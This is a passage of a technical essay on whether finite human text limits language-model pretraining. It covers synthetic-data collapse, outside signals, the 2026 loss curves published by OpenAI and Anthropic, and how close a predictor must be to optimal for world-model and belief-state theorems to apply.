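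Changes to training can slow the damage when human data are scarce. *ForTIFAI* (2025) tests a loss that ignores tokens the model already predicts with high confidence, since repeated training on them strengthens common patterns at the expense of rare ones. Accuracy still fell over six rounds of training on generated text, but it stayed well above the accuracy achieved with the standard loss. According to *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026), models trained with this method tolerate 2.3 times as much synthetic data before collapse. The same paper cites a proof that removing generated text in which the model has low confidence can prevent collapse, and a study in which biased selection sped up collapse.

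These remedies can themselves worsen text prediction. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* reports that focal loss, a related method that gives less weight to confident predictions, leaves a self-trained model underconfident. The model's accuracy may hold up while its probabilities, and therefore its loss, get worse. A single adjustment that sharpens all the probabilities largely corrects this.

### Signals from outside the corpus

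The data processing inequality applies only if the training procedure has no other access to the source. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) distinguishes computation, which makes existing information easier to reach, from observation, intervention or independent verification, which can add information. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* makes the stronger claim that synthetic data can be effective only when the pipeline includes such outside signals. This is true of the corpus-limited optimum, but the self-distillation results show that models with limited compute can benefit from synthetic data without those signals.

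The result of running a program is one of the easiest signals to obtain. A model can write many candidate solutions to a programming problem, run them against tests and train only on those that pass. If one candidate in ten passes and the model can predict results only from this pass rate, each result provides about 0.33 nats of information on average. A proof checker provides the same kind of signal for mathematics by testing whether each step of a formal proof follows from the rules.

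These signals are new to a trained network, but not necessarily to a predictor with unlimited compute. The output of a self-contained program follows from its code and inputs, and the validity of a proof follows from the axioms. Program runs and proof checks therefore mostly turn computation into usable knowledge, as AlphaZero's games did. But the output of a program that reads a sensor or a live database also depends on facts that the corpus may not contain.

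Checking also gives some protection against collapse, because the checker judges solutions independently of the model that wrote them. But it tests only for correctness, so if a model keeps producing easy proofs in one familiar style, they can all pass while rarer methods disappear from the training data.

Experiments and measurements add information that existing text does not contain. If nobody has recorded how a new alloy behaves at high temperature, computation on existing text may not settle the question, however much is done, but a laboratory test can. The result may confirm or refute what a model would have predicted from the literature, and training on it can correct errors that generated text would repeat.

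Images and video also record facts that nobody wrote down, but much of their detail is hard to learn from. Finzi and colleagues compared equal numbers of tokens from web text, chess games and small images. For the models they trained, more than 99 percent of the information in the images was unpredictable detail, such as exact pixel values, and text had the most learnable structure, which they call epiplexity. Text also had the highest estimated epiplexity when they extrapolated to a trillion tokens of each kind. A trillion tokens of video are therefore a poor substitute for a trillion tokens of writing, though the supply of video may be large enough to make up some of the difference.

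Of the sources of new information, records of how people use AI systems are the closest to new human text. A conversation with a chatbot contains the user's questions, corrections and complaints, and an edited draft shows which words a person chose to change. Shumailov and colleagues expect such data to become more valuable as AI text spreads across the web. Developers can train on the user's words, which come from a person, separately from the chatbot's replies. However, people write to a chatbot differently from how they write a novel or a news report.

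### Facts about the world and facts about writing

An outside signal can make a model more capable without improving its predictions of human text. In the terms of Xu and Raginsky, let Y be the next token, X the preceding text and Zⁿ the corpus. If a signal S bears on the next token only through the unknown properties of the source, it lowers the minimum excess risk by exactly

I(S; Y | X, Zⁿ),

the information that S gives about the next token to someone who already has the preceding text and the corpus. For text generated from the corpus alone, this is zero. For other signals, it depends on how far the facts they reveal affect what people write.

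In mathematics, for example, a proof checker can help a model discover a theorem that no person knows. This makes the model better at mathematics, but it hardly helps the model predict what people write, because they have not written about the theorem. Correct knowledge can even mislead a predictor. If students often write 398 as the product of 17 and 24, the best predictor of their homework must assign that wrong answer a substantial probability. A calculator gives the correct product, 408, but no information about how often students get it wrong.

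The same is true of chess. Self-play can teach a program to find the best move, but predicting a game between beginners also requires knowing which mistakes beginners make. A program that put nearly all its probability on the best move would have a high loss on their games.

The two kinds of information overlap where people write accurately about things that a model can observe or calculate. For example, astronomical software can calculate the date of a future eclipse, and that date will appear in newspapers and travel guides. A model that reads the software's output can therefore achieve a lower loss on those texts, even if no document in the corpus gives the date. The output would help little in predicting the words around the date, such as the reporter's opening or the name of a hotel on the eclipse's path. More human writing, including records of use, gives direct evidence about those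 words, while program tests and proof checks are rarely relevant to them.

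## What the loss records of leading models show

Only losses can show whether models are still improving at predicting text, which better results in mathematics or chess do not show, and leading developers rarely publish them. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of its base models, which have finished pretraining but not the later stage of reinforcement learning, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to adopt loss as a shared measure of progress. His chart covers 13 models, all tested on the same held-out text from OpenAI's codebase. It gives their log-perplexity, which is another name for cross-entropy loss (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*).

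GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 nats per token and GPT-4 about 0.91. GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years after GPT-4, was hardly better. Between the two, only GPT-4.5, a larger model, was clearly better than GPT-4, at 0.876. After GPT-5.2, the loss dropped quickly, to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased model.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), from the research organisation METR, fits two joined straight lines to the record, leaving out the unreleased model. In this fit, the loss fell by about 0.022 nats a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. METR later widened the estimate to between four and ten times, depending on the fit, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Standard scaling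 laws would suggest a slowdown instead. If parameters and text grow by the same factor every year, each reducible term of the loss shrinks by a constant percentage, so the yearly fall in nats gets smaller.

Anthropic replied on 4 December with its own loss curve, in an article by its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan. The table gives some of both companies' figures, as reported in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The last column is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

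| Developer | Model | Loss on the developer's own code | Capability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| OpenAI | o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| OpenAI | o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| OpenAI | Unreleased, November 2026 | 0.732 | – |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
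| Anthropic | Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Anthropic | Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic | Unreleased, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's losses are not comparable, because each company used its own code. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports that only the slopes can be compared. It is safest to compare each company's recent slope with its earlier one, since that ratio does not depend on units. Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.020 a year from Claude 1 in March 2023 to Mythos Preview in April 2026. Counting unreleased models, it fell by another 0.025 by November, or about 0.043 a year. Anthropic's slope therefore roughly doubled, far less than OpenAI's sevenfold change.

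The world's total supply of human text was not what kept the loss of OpenAI's base models near 0.90 until the end of 2025, although that long plateau looked like what the "peak data" argument predicted. The loss then started falling again, and the stock of human text grows by at most about 10 percent a year, which is too slow to explain the change.

### What could have lowered the loss

More compute might be enough. Suppose that OpenAI increased parameters and text together and that the reducible loss shrinks with an exponent of one third, close to the fitted values for web text. If the entropy floor of the test code is F, going from GPT-4o's loss to GPT-6.2 Astra's requires the text to grow by a factor of

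((0.904 − F)/(0.761 − F))³,

and the compute by the square of that factor.

| Assumed floor F | Growth in text | Growth in compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7 times | 2.8 times |
| 0.5 | 3.7 times | 14 times |
| 0.7 | 37 times | 1,400 times |

If compute grew fourfold a year, it increased about 32 times in the two and a half years between these models. That would explain the whole fall in loss if the floor is below about 0.58. That much compute would require less than six times as much text, which the filtered web could probably supply. If the floor is near 0.7, more compute and text of the same kind could not plausibly explain the whole fall. Nobody knows the floor for this code. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) notes that Pachocki himself lists the unknown floor among the measure's difficulties.

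However, steady growth in compute would not produce a long flat stretch followed by a steep fall. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong, suggests a simple reason for the timing. gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once, and that it could also draw on computing power its earlier base models had not used. gw cites a remark by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that a model of about March 2026 brought together two years of research. gw presents this account as the explanation that others must improve on, not as established fact, and criticises METR for leaving it out.

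GPT-4.5 gives this account some support. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.5 scored about the same as GPT-4.5, so the first part of the 2026 fall only regained a level that OpenAI had reached in February 2025. From GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the loss fell by 0.115 nats in about 21 months, or 0.066 a year, which is three times the earlier rate rather than seven times. Anthropic's curve is also consistent with this account, because its loss kept falling before 2026 and so it had less to catch up on.

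Better algorithms are another candidate. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) states that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years, and that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. He still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers also need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

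The statement is good evidence that much of the progress did not come from larger training runs. It is weaker evidence that models need less text, because an algorithm can reduce compute without reducing the data required. A mixture-of-experts model, for example, uses only some of its parameters for each token, so each token takes fewer operations, but the model may need just as many tokens. Only a method that lets a model learn more from each token lowers the data-limited plateau.

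The effects of compute and algorithms are also hard to separate. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many algorithms help more in larger runs. In his invented example, a mixture of experts improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 operations and 4 at 10^25. If a company adopts the method and then enlarges its runs, part of the gain comes from the combination of the two changes, and there is no single correct way to divide it between them.

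Better data may matter as much as either. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with combinations of model designs and public corpora from 2019 to 2025. In runs of up to 10^19 operations, newer corpora improved compute efficiency 12.0-fold and newer model designs 3.7-fold, and the two gains were mostly independent. They warn that careful filtering may matter less for large models, which have room for more low-quality text, and that new designs may have helped mainly by making much larger runs possible. They did not test synthetic text.

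Their work also shows a weakness in using the OpenAI record to choose between causes. They scored their models on ten benchmarks instead of by loss, because loss on one fixed text isn't a fair way to compare models trained on different corpora. OpenAI's training data must have changed a lot between GPT-3.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra. If newer training sets contain more code, or code more like OpenAI's, loss on OpenAI's test code falls even if the models are no better at learning from text. Raschka says the share of code in the training mix is probably one source of further gains. Newer training sets also contain more documentation and examples for any software library that was new when OpenAI's programmers wrote the test code.

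Kaplan's compute figure allows a rough estimate of how much text Anthropic's models needed. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^26 operations processes about 18 trillion tokens, less than a fifth of the filtered web. If so, Anthropic has lowered its loss without nearly using up the supply. But developers often train smaller models on more text. Patel and Han put the extreme at 100 times the usual ratio, where the same compute would train a 90-billion-parameter model on about 180 trillion tokens. We therefore can't conclude from the compute figure alone that text was plentiful.

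### Whether the acceleration is an artefact

Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits the test set is small.

A small test set makes the estimate of each model's loss uncertain. Differences between models are less uncertain, because all the models predict the same passages and an unusually hard passage raises every model's loss. The more serious risk is that the passages are unrepresentative. For example, if they contain many instances of a few coding conventions, a model that learns those conventions will improve much more on the test than on other code.

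The tokenizer is another possible source of error, because OpenAI changed it between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and the chart may not correct for this. Suppose the new tokenizer packs 5 percent more code into each token. A model that predicts code equally well would then have a 5 percent higher loss per token, so GPT-4's loss of 0.91 would become about 0.96. GPT-4o's 0.904 would be a real improvement, but the chart shows almost none of it. This error could make progress before 2026 look too slow and so exaggerate the acceleration. It could not produce the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed the tokenizer again, to one that splits code into smaller pieces.

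Details of training and testing can also shift the loss. According to 机器之心, Kaplan's examples include how a developer lowers the learning rate at the end of training, whether the model has additional training objectives, and how the test text is formatted. Kaplan says a developer under a loss limit could use these to make a model look worse at little commercial cost. They could also distort a comparison between honest measurements if OpenAI's practice changed over the years.

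Anthropic's curve is the best evidence against the objection that a flaw in OpenAI's test set caused the faster fall in loss. Anthropic used different code and different models, so that flaw could not have caused the faster fall in its curve. But the acceleration is less clear in Anthropic's curve, so it is better evidence for the direction of the change than for its size.

METR found no matching break in early 2026 in either the Epoch Capabilities Index or its own index. This is only weak evidence against a break in the loss, so it gives Ord's suspicion little support. Three METR researchers suggested on 5 December that models also differ in how well they use many output tokens, for instance to reason through a problem, and that progress in this skill can raise benchmark scores when loss hardly changes. In the table of losses, the index rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3 while the loss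 fell by only 0.002 nats, and GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower index. Kaplan attributes such gains to reinforcement learning.

### From one company's code to human text

Neither company's loss on its own code has reached a plateau, whatever caused the fall, but the curves do not show that the data term for human text in general is approaching zero.

A larger model, or training text closer to the test text, can lower the loss without changing the data term. The size of the recent fall also suggests that more general text was not its main cause. OpenAI's loss on code has fallen by 0.143 nats since GPT-4o. For a model trained on 10 trillion tokens, the whole data term is 0.08 nats in the loss law as fitted by Hoffmann's team and 0.04 nats as fitted by Besiroglu and colleagues. Those fits describe a broad mixture of text, and the data term for code could be much larger. If so,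 the fall on code is a poor guide to the data term for other text.

Loss on code can fall substantially while loss on prose stays the same. This happened when Roberts and colleagues added rewritten text to the training set of a 22-billion-parameter model. A developer that adds code to its training mix could see the same pattern. Developers have good reason to prioritize code, so their tests may cover the kind of text on which their models have improved most.

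Code also differs from obituaries and local news in how much it depends on rare facts. The loss on a company's codebase depends partly on conventions that recur in many files, which a model can learn from other code or infer from the preceding text. Obituaries and local news reports are hard to predict largely because they contain details specific to one person or place. If few other documents contain those details, getting better at modeling code does not help a model predict them.

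### Disclosures that would separate the causes

To tell a data limit from other causes, outsiders would need to know how many unique human tokens each model was trained on, for how many epochs, and what share of the training text was synthetic. OpenAI's public summary for GPT-6 Astra gives only a lower bound on the total text. If the loss fell while the amount of unique human text stayed constant, the improvement would have to come from compute, algorithms or synthetic text. If unique human text grew tenfold, much of the improvement might come from the added text, and developers cannot increase that supply tenfold again.

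Raschka would like to see the losses plotted against training compute instead of dates. Even that plot would mix changes in method with changes in scale. To separate them, Davidson proposes that companies train models with their new algorithms at the previous year's compute. An equally useful test for the data limit would keep the corpus fixed and increase the compute, tuning the method at each compute level, until the loss stopped falling.

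The most direct measure would be loss on recent human prose, calculated per byte so that differences between tokenizers don't matter. The text would have to be newer than every model's training data and written without AI. Newer models would still have an advantage because they know more about recent events, so the test should compare models on text written the same length of time after their training data end. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set for all the leading companies. Separate results for fiction, news, correspondence and code would show whether the steep fall in loss on code also occurs in other human writing.

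## How close to optimal a predictor must be for optimality theorems to apply

Some theorems about optimal predictors hold only at the exact optimum, while others allow a stated amount of error. That error may be something other than excess loss, such as how often an agent fails at its tasks. Even a complete record of a model's loss on human prose would therefore not show whether a given theorem applies to it.

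### Causal models from adaptation

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, ask what an agent must know if it keeps making good decisions after its environment changes. The agent observes part of the environment and makes one decision, such as a diagnosis, that does not affect the environment. The changes are *local interventions*, which alter one variable by a rule that does not depend on the others, such as fixing it at a certain value. The agent knows which change has happened but gets no further training.

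Their first theorem assumes that the agent makes the best possible decision after every local intervention and every random mixture of them. An observer who knows the agent's goal can use those decisions alone to reconstruct a causal model of everything that affects the outcome, including which variables influence which and with what probabilities. The only exceptions are environments with very finely tuned probabilities.

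The second theorem allows regret, the amount by which the agent's expected payoff falls short of the best possible. If regret is at most δ after every change, the observer can still reconstruct an approximate model. For small δ, the model's errors grow in proportion to δ, and it may omit weak causal links. For example, suppose a doctor moves to a ward where every patient has had a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. If the doctor still judges the patients' risks well after any such change, the doctor must know roughly how treatments, diseases and symptoms affect one another.

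Prediction counts as a decision in this setting, so in principle the theorems cover text predictors as well as agents. But they apply only if the predictor does well after every intervention, and a low loss on ordinary text does not show that it does.

### World models from reaching goals

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider agents that take many actions to reach a goal. Each goal is a sequence of at most n sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences. The agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. The agent always sees the full state of its environment, which has finitely many states, and it can get from any state to any other.

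A world model here is a set of estimates P̂ of the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The theorem states that the agent's choices determine such estimates, with errors of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The proof uses goals that work like bets. For example, the agent must try an action 100 times, and its first move commits it to getting a certain result either at most 40 times or more than 40 times. A competent agent usually commits to the more likely option. An observer can estimate the probability of the result by changing the threshold and noting where the agent switches from one option to the other.

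This theorem allows a lot of failure if the goals are long. For a result with a probability of one half and goals of up to 101 sub-goals, the error is at most 0.075 when δ is 10 percent and 0.10 when δ is 50 percent. But if the result has a probability of only 1 percent and δ is 10 percent, the bound is 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself, so the agent need not know that the result can happen at all. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action needs no world model.

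Later work relaxes the theorem's assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that choose partly at random, if δ is below one half, and to environments that the agent only partly observes. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici et al., 2026) proves a version for agents that receive their goals in language. This version allows an agent to exceed the regret limit on a minority of tasks, but the resulting world model covers only the actions that the agent can use to carry out its intentions.

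These results concern agents, so they apply to a language model once developers have trained it to carry out long tasks, but not to a base model that only predicts text. For the trained model, the relevant measure is its success rate, which developers can measure directly and raise without more human text. A base model's output is already a set of transition probabilities for text, so there is no need to infer them from its choices, and the theorems do not show what the model represents about the world the text describes.

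### Belief states from next-token prediction

The third case does concern text predictors. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) starts from a theorem about optimal prediction. A predictor's *belief state* is the set of probabilities it assigns to the source's hidden states. If a recurrent network, which carries one running state from token to token, predicts every next token as well as possible, that running state must contain all the information about the past that helps to predict the entire future. Two passages may give the same probabilities for the next token but different ones for later tokens, so a network that discarded the difference between the passages would predict those later tokens worse.

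The theorem does not cover transformers directly, because a transformer can look back at the earlier text at every step. Shai and colleagues therefore tested the claim empirically on small transformers, using sources with three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. A linear map from the networks' activations recovered the belief states, and it became more accurate as the loss approached the optimum. For one source, in which many belief states give the same next-token probabilities, distances between the represented states matched distances between the true belief states (R² = 0.95) much more closely than they matched distances between next-token probabilities (R² = 0.31).

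This is good evidence that training produces belief states in simple settings, but it provides no error bound. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that the theory mainly concerns optimal prediction and that more work is needed on what happens when prediction is less than optimal. Even a transformer that predicts optimally need not store belief states in this linear form, since someone has set a transformer's weights by hand to solve one of these tasks perfectly without it.

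*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* tests larger models that are near but not at the optimum. Six open models read sequences of 20,000 tokens from 40 artificial sources, and linear maps recovered the belief states with R² between 0.83 and 0.99. Changing the represented belief state shifted the models' predictions toward those that fit the new state. But the predictions were no more accurate than a short memory allows. Qwen3.5-9B's predictions typically matched those of an ideal predictor that sees only the last three to five tokens. The models may therefore have belief states, but their accuracy alone does not prove it.

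*Prediction with a Short Memory* (Sharan, Kakade and colleagues, 2016) shows how general this problem is. It proves that if the past and future of a sequence share I nats of information, the best predictor that sees only the last ℓ tokens has an average excess loss of at most I/ℓ. When a short-memory predictor does badly at a token, that token gives it information about the past, which it can use while the token stays in view. The amount of such information is limited, so the predictor cannot do badly for long.

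For a source with a million hidden states, the information I that past and future share is at most ln 1,000,000, or 13.8 nats. A memory of 384 tokens is therefore enough to keep the average excess loss over the optimal predictor to 0.036 nats, however far back the dependencies reach. Nobody can give the corresponding figure for human text. If Hilberg's hypothesis is right, I grows without limit as texts get longer.

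### What an average gap leaves open

The data term at the full effective stock of text is also 0.036 nats, according to the original fit with its exponent rounded. Pinsker's inequality limits how far predictions can be from optimal for a given excess loss. It states that the total variation distance between two sets of next-token probabilities, which is the amount of probability that must be moved to make them equal, is at most √(KL/2). An average excess of 0.036 nats therefore allows an average distance of up to √0.018, or about 0.13. For example, a model that gives two equally likely words probabilities of 63 and 37 percent has a distance of 0.13 and an excess of about 0.035 nats. With the refit's data term of 0.011 nats, the limit is 0.07.

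The guarantee weakens quickly for longer passages because the excess adds up from token to token. With an average excess of 0.036 nats per token, Pinsker's bound on the distance between the model's and the source's probabilities for whole passages exceeds one after 55 tokens. This distance can never be larger than one, so the bound gives no information beyond that length.

The table shows four ways errors could produce an average excess of 0.036 nats, assuming for simplicity that the next token at the affected places is certain.

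| Share of tokens affected | Excess at those tokens | Probability the model gives the right token there | Average distance over all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.036 nats | 96% | 0.035 |
| 10% | 0.36 nats | 70% | 0.030 |
| 1% | 3.6 nats | 2.7% | 0.010 |
| 0.1% | 36 nats | practically zero | 0.001 |

The model in the third row predicts perfectly 99 percent of the time and is nearly useless the other 1 percent. Its average distance is smaller than that of the model in the first row, although most people would consider the first model more reliable.

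Finite text tends to produce uneven errors because a corpus has the fewest examples of rare contexts. In the rare-pattern model, all the excess loss falls on patterns missing from the corpus. If each such pattern has 1,000 equally likely answers, a model that has not seen it loses ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. An average excess of 0.036 nats then means failure at about one token in 190 and no error anywhere else. Real errors are surely less concentrated, but a small average does not rule out errors this concentrated, so it does not show what a model has learned about rare contexts.

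A model with an average excess loss of 0.036 nats could fail to distinguish two kinds of context with completely different continuations, as long as they make up no more than about 5 percent of the text. Suppose the two kinds are equally common and together make up a share w of all text, and the model gives the same prediction for both. Its average excess loss is smallest if it predicts the average of the two correct probability distributions. When the correct continuations never overlap, that minimum is w ln 2, which reaches 0.036 nats when w is about 5 percent.

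*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves a similar result for agents. It assumes only that average regret is low, so an agent may do badly on some tasks. Suppose the agent bets on whether an event will follow a history, and the event has a probability of at least 75 percent after one history and at most 25 percent after another. If the average regret is 1 percent, the agent's memory can treat two such histories as the same in at most 3 percent of the tests. Under the theorem, an agent must remember a distinction only if the tests involve it often enough.

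A model can also score almost perfectly and still be seriously wrong about the structure behind a sequence. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, prove that a model recovers the rules of a finite system if it always allows exactly the legal next tokens. Being right almost all the time does not guarantee this. In their example, players drop disks into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A model that always gives each column the same probability contains no information about the board, but its choice is legal in more than 99 percent of positions. If the players choose at random among the open columns, its loss is also close to optimal, because it makes errors only after a column fills up.

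Vafa and colleagues found the same problem in transformers trained on taxi routes in Manhattan. The models nearly always predicted legal turns and usually found the shortest route. But the street map that the researchers reconstructed from these predictions contained impossible streets, and the models' route-finding broke down when the researchers forced detours.

### Inputs the source never produces

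More text gradually improves predictions in rare contexts, but no amount of it determines how a model behaves on inputs that the source never produces. Two models that make the same predictions on all text from the source have the same loss, even if they respond very differently to other inputs, and both could be exactly at the entropy floor.

Richens and Everitt give a causal version of this problem. With enough examples of two variables, a learner can find out exactly how often each combination of values occurs, but these frequencies are generally consistent with causation in either direction. For example, a learner cannot tell from records of barometer readings and storms whether a falling reading causes storms. To find out, someone would have to move the needle by hand, and the records include no case of this. Human text helps because people write about experiments like this, but it does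 not determine how a model will respond to a prompt unlike anything people write.

What a model does with such inputs depends on its design and training. Detkov and Thomson (2026) demonstrate this in *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?* with artificial worlds of 1,024 states. In one, each action has an opposite that undoes it, as a step left undoes a step right. They withheld 5 percent of the moves, all of which could be deduced from this rule and the other 95 percent. Models trained in the usual way, to predict each next state from the states and actions before it, learned the observed moves perfectly but did no better than chance on the withheld ones.

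Detkov and Thomson then trained models on the same paths but hid the intermediate states, so the models had to work out the combined effect of several actions. For three kinds of rule, including this one, accuracy on the withheld moves averaged 96 percent. Neither method worked for a fourth kind, in which repeating an action a fixed number of times leads back to the start. Both methods used the same observed moves, so the difference in behaviour came from the training, not the amount of data.

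### Two readings of the finite limit

Whether finite text prevents optimality theorems from applying to language models depends on the theorem. If a theorem requires optimal prediction, models trained on finite text don't meet its conditions, because their loss stays above the entropy floor. Their remaining errors are probably concentrated in rare contexts, where the theorem would be most informative. But a theorem doesn't need the infinite-data limit if researchers can restate it with a bounded error or for the best predictor that the corpus allows.

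The exact theorem about causal models assumes an optimal predictor, so it describes no real system, but a version that allows some regret (a shortfall from optimal performance) reaches a similar conclusion. Text predictors may still not meet that version's conditions, which include predicting well after every intervention. A larger corpus from the same source would not show that a model does this. Evidence about interventions might, whether it comes from experiments or from written accounts of them.

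The second reading fits the world-model theorem best, because the theorem allowed for error from the start. Richens and colleagues add that the theorem still holds if the agent is nearly optimal according to its own model of the environment instead of the true one, in which case an observer recovers the agent's model. An agent that learned from a limited corpus could therefore have a consistent world model that is wrong wherever the corpus was misleading. The first reading is still partly right about rare results, which a finite corpus covers worst and which the error bound also does not settle.

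The first reading is strongest for belief states, because that theorem makes no allowance for error. In principle, the theorem can be restated for a finite corpus. The weighted average of candidate sources that gives the corpus-limited optimum is itself a source, and the Bayesian predictor is exactly optimal for it, so the theorem about recurrent networks applies to this source without unlimited data. The belief state then includes the probabilities of the candidate sources and of the hidden states within each one.

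But a trained model would have to reach that optimum, and nobody has shown that one does. Kim and colleagues considerably lowered the loss on a fixed corpus by changing only the training method, so standard training clearly falls short of the optimum. Even after the restatement, then, the belief-state theorem needs an error bound to be useful. The calculation about merged contexts gives a simple bound for predictions, but it does not show how a model represents the distinctions it makes.

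In that calculation, the guarantee gets stronger gradually as more text lowers the loss, with no particular loss at which it begins to hold. If the data term of the original fit were the only excess loss, a model trained on 33 trillion tokens could fail to distinguish contexts with completely different continuations in up to 8 percent of text. With the full effective stock of 300 trillion tokens, the limit would be between 4 and 5 percent. The guarantee does not cover contexts rarer than the limit.
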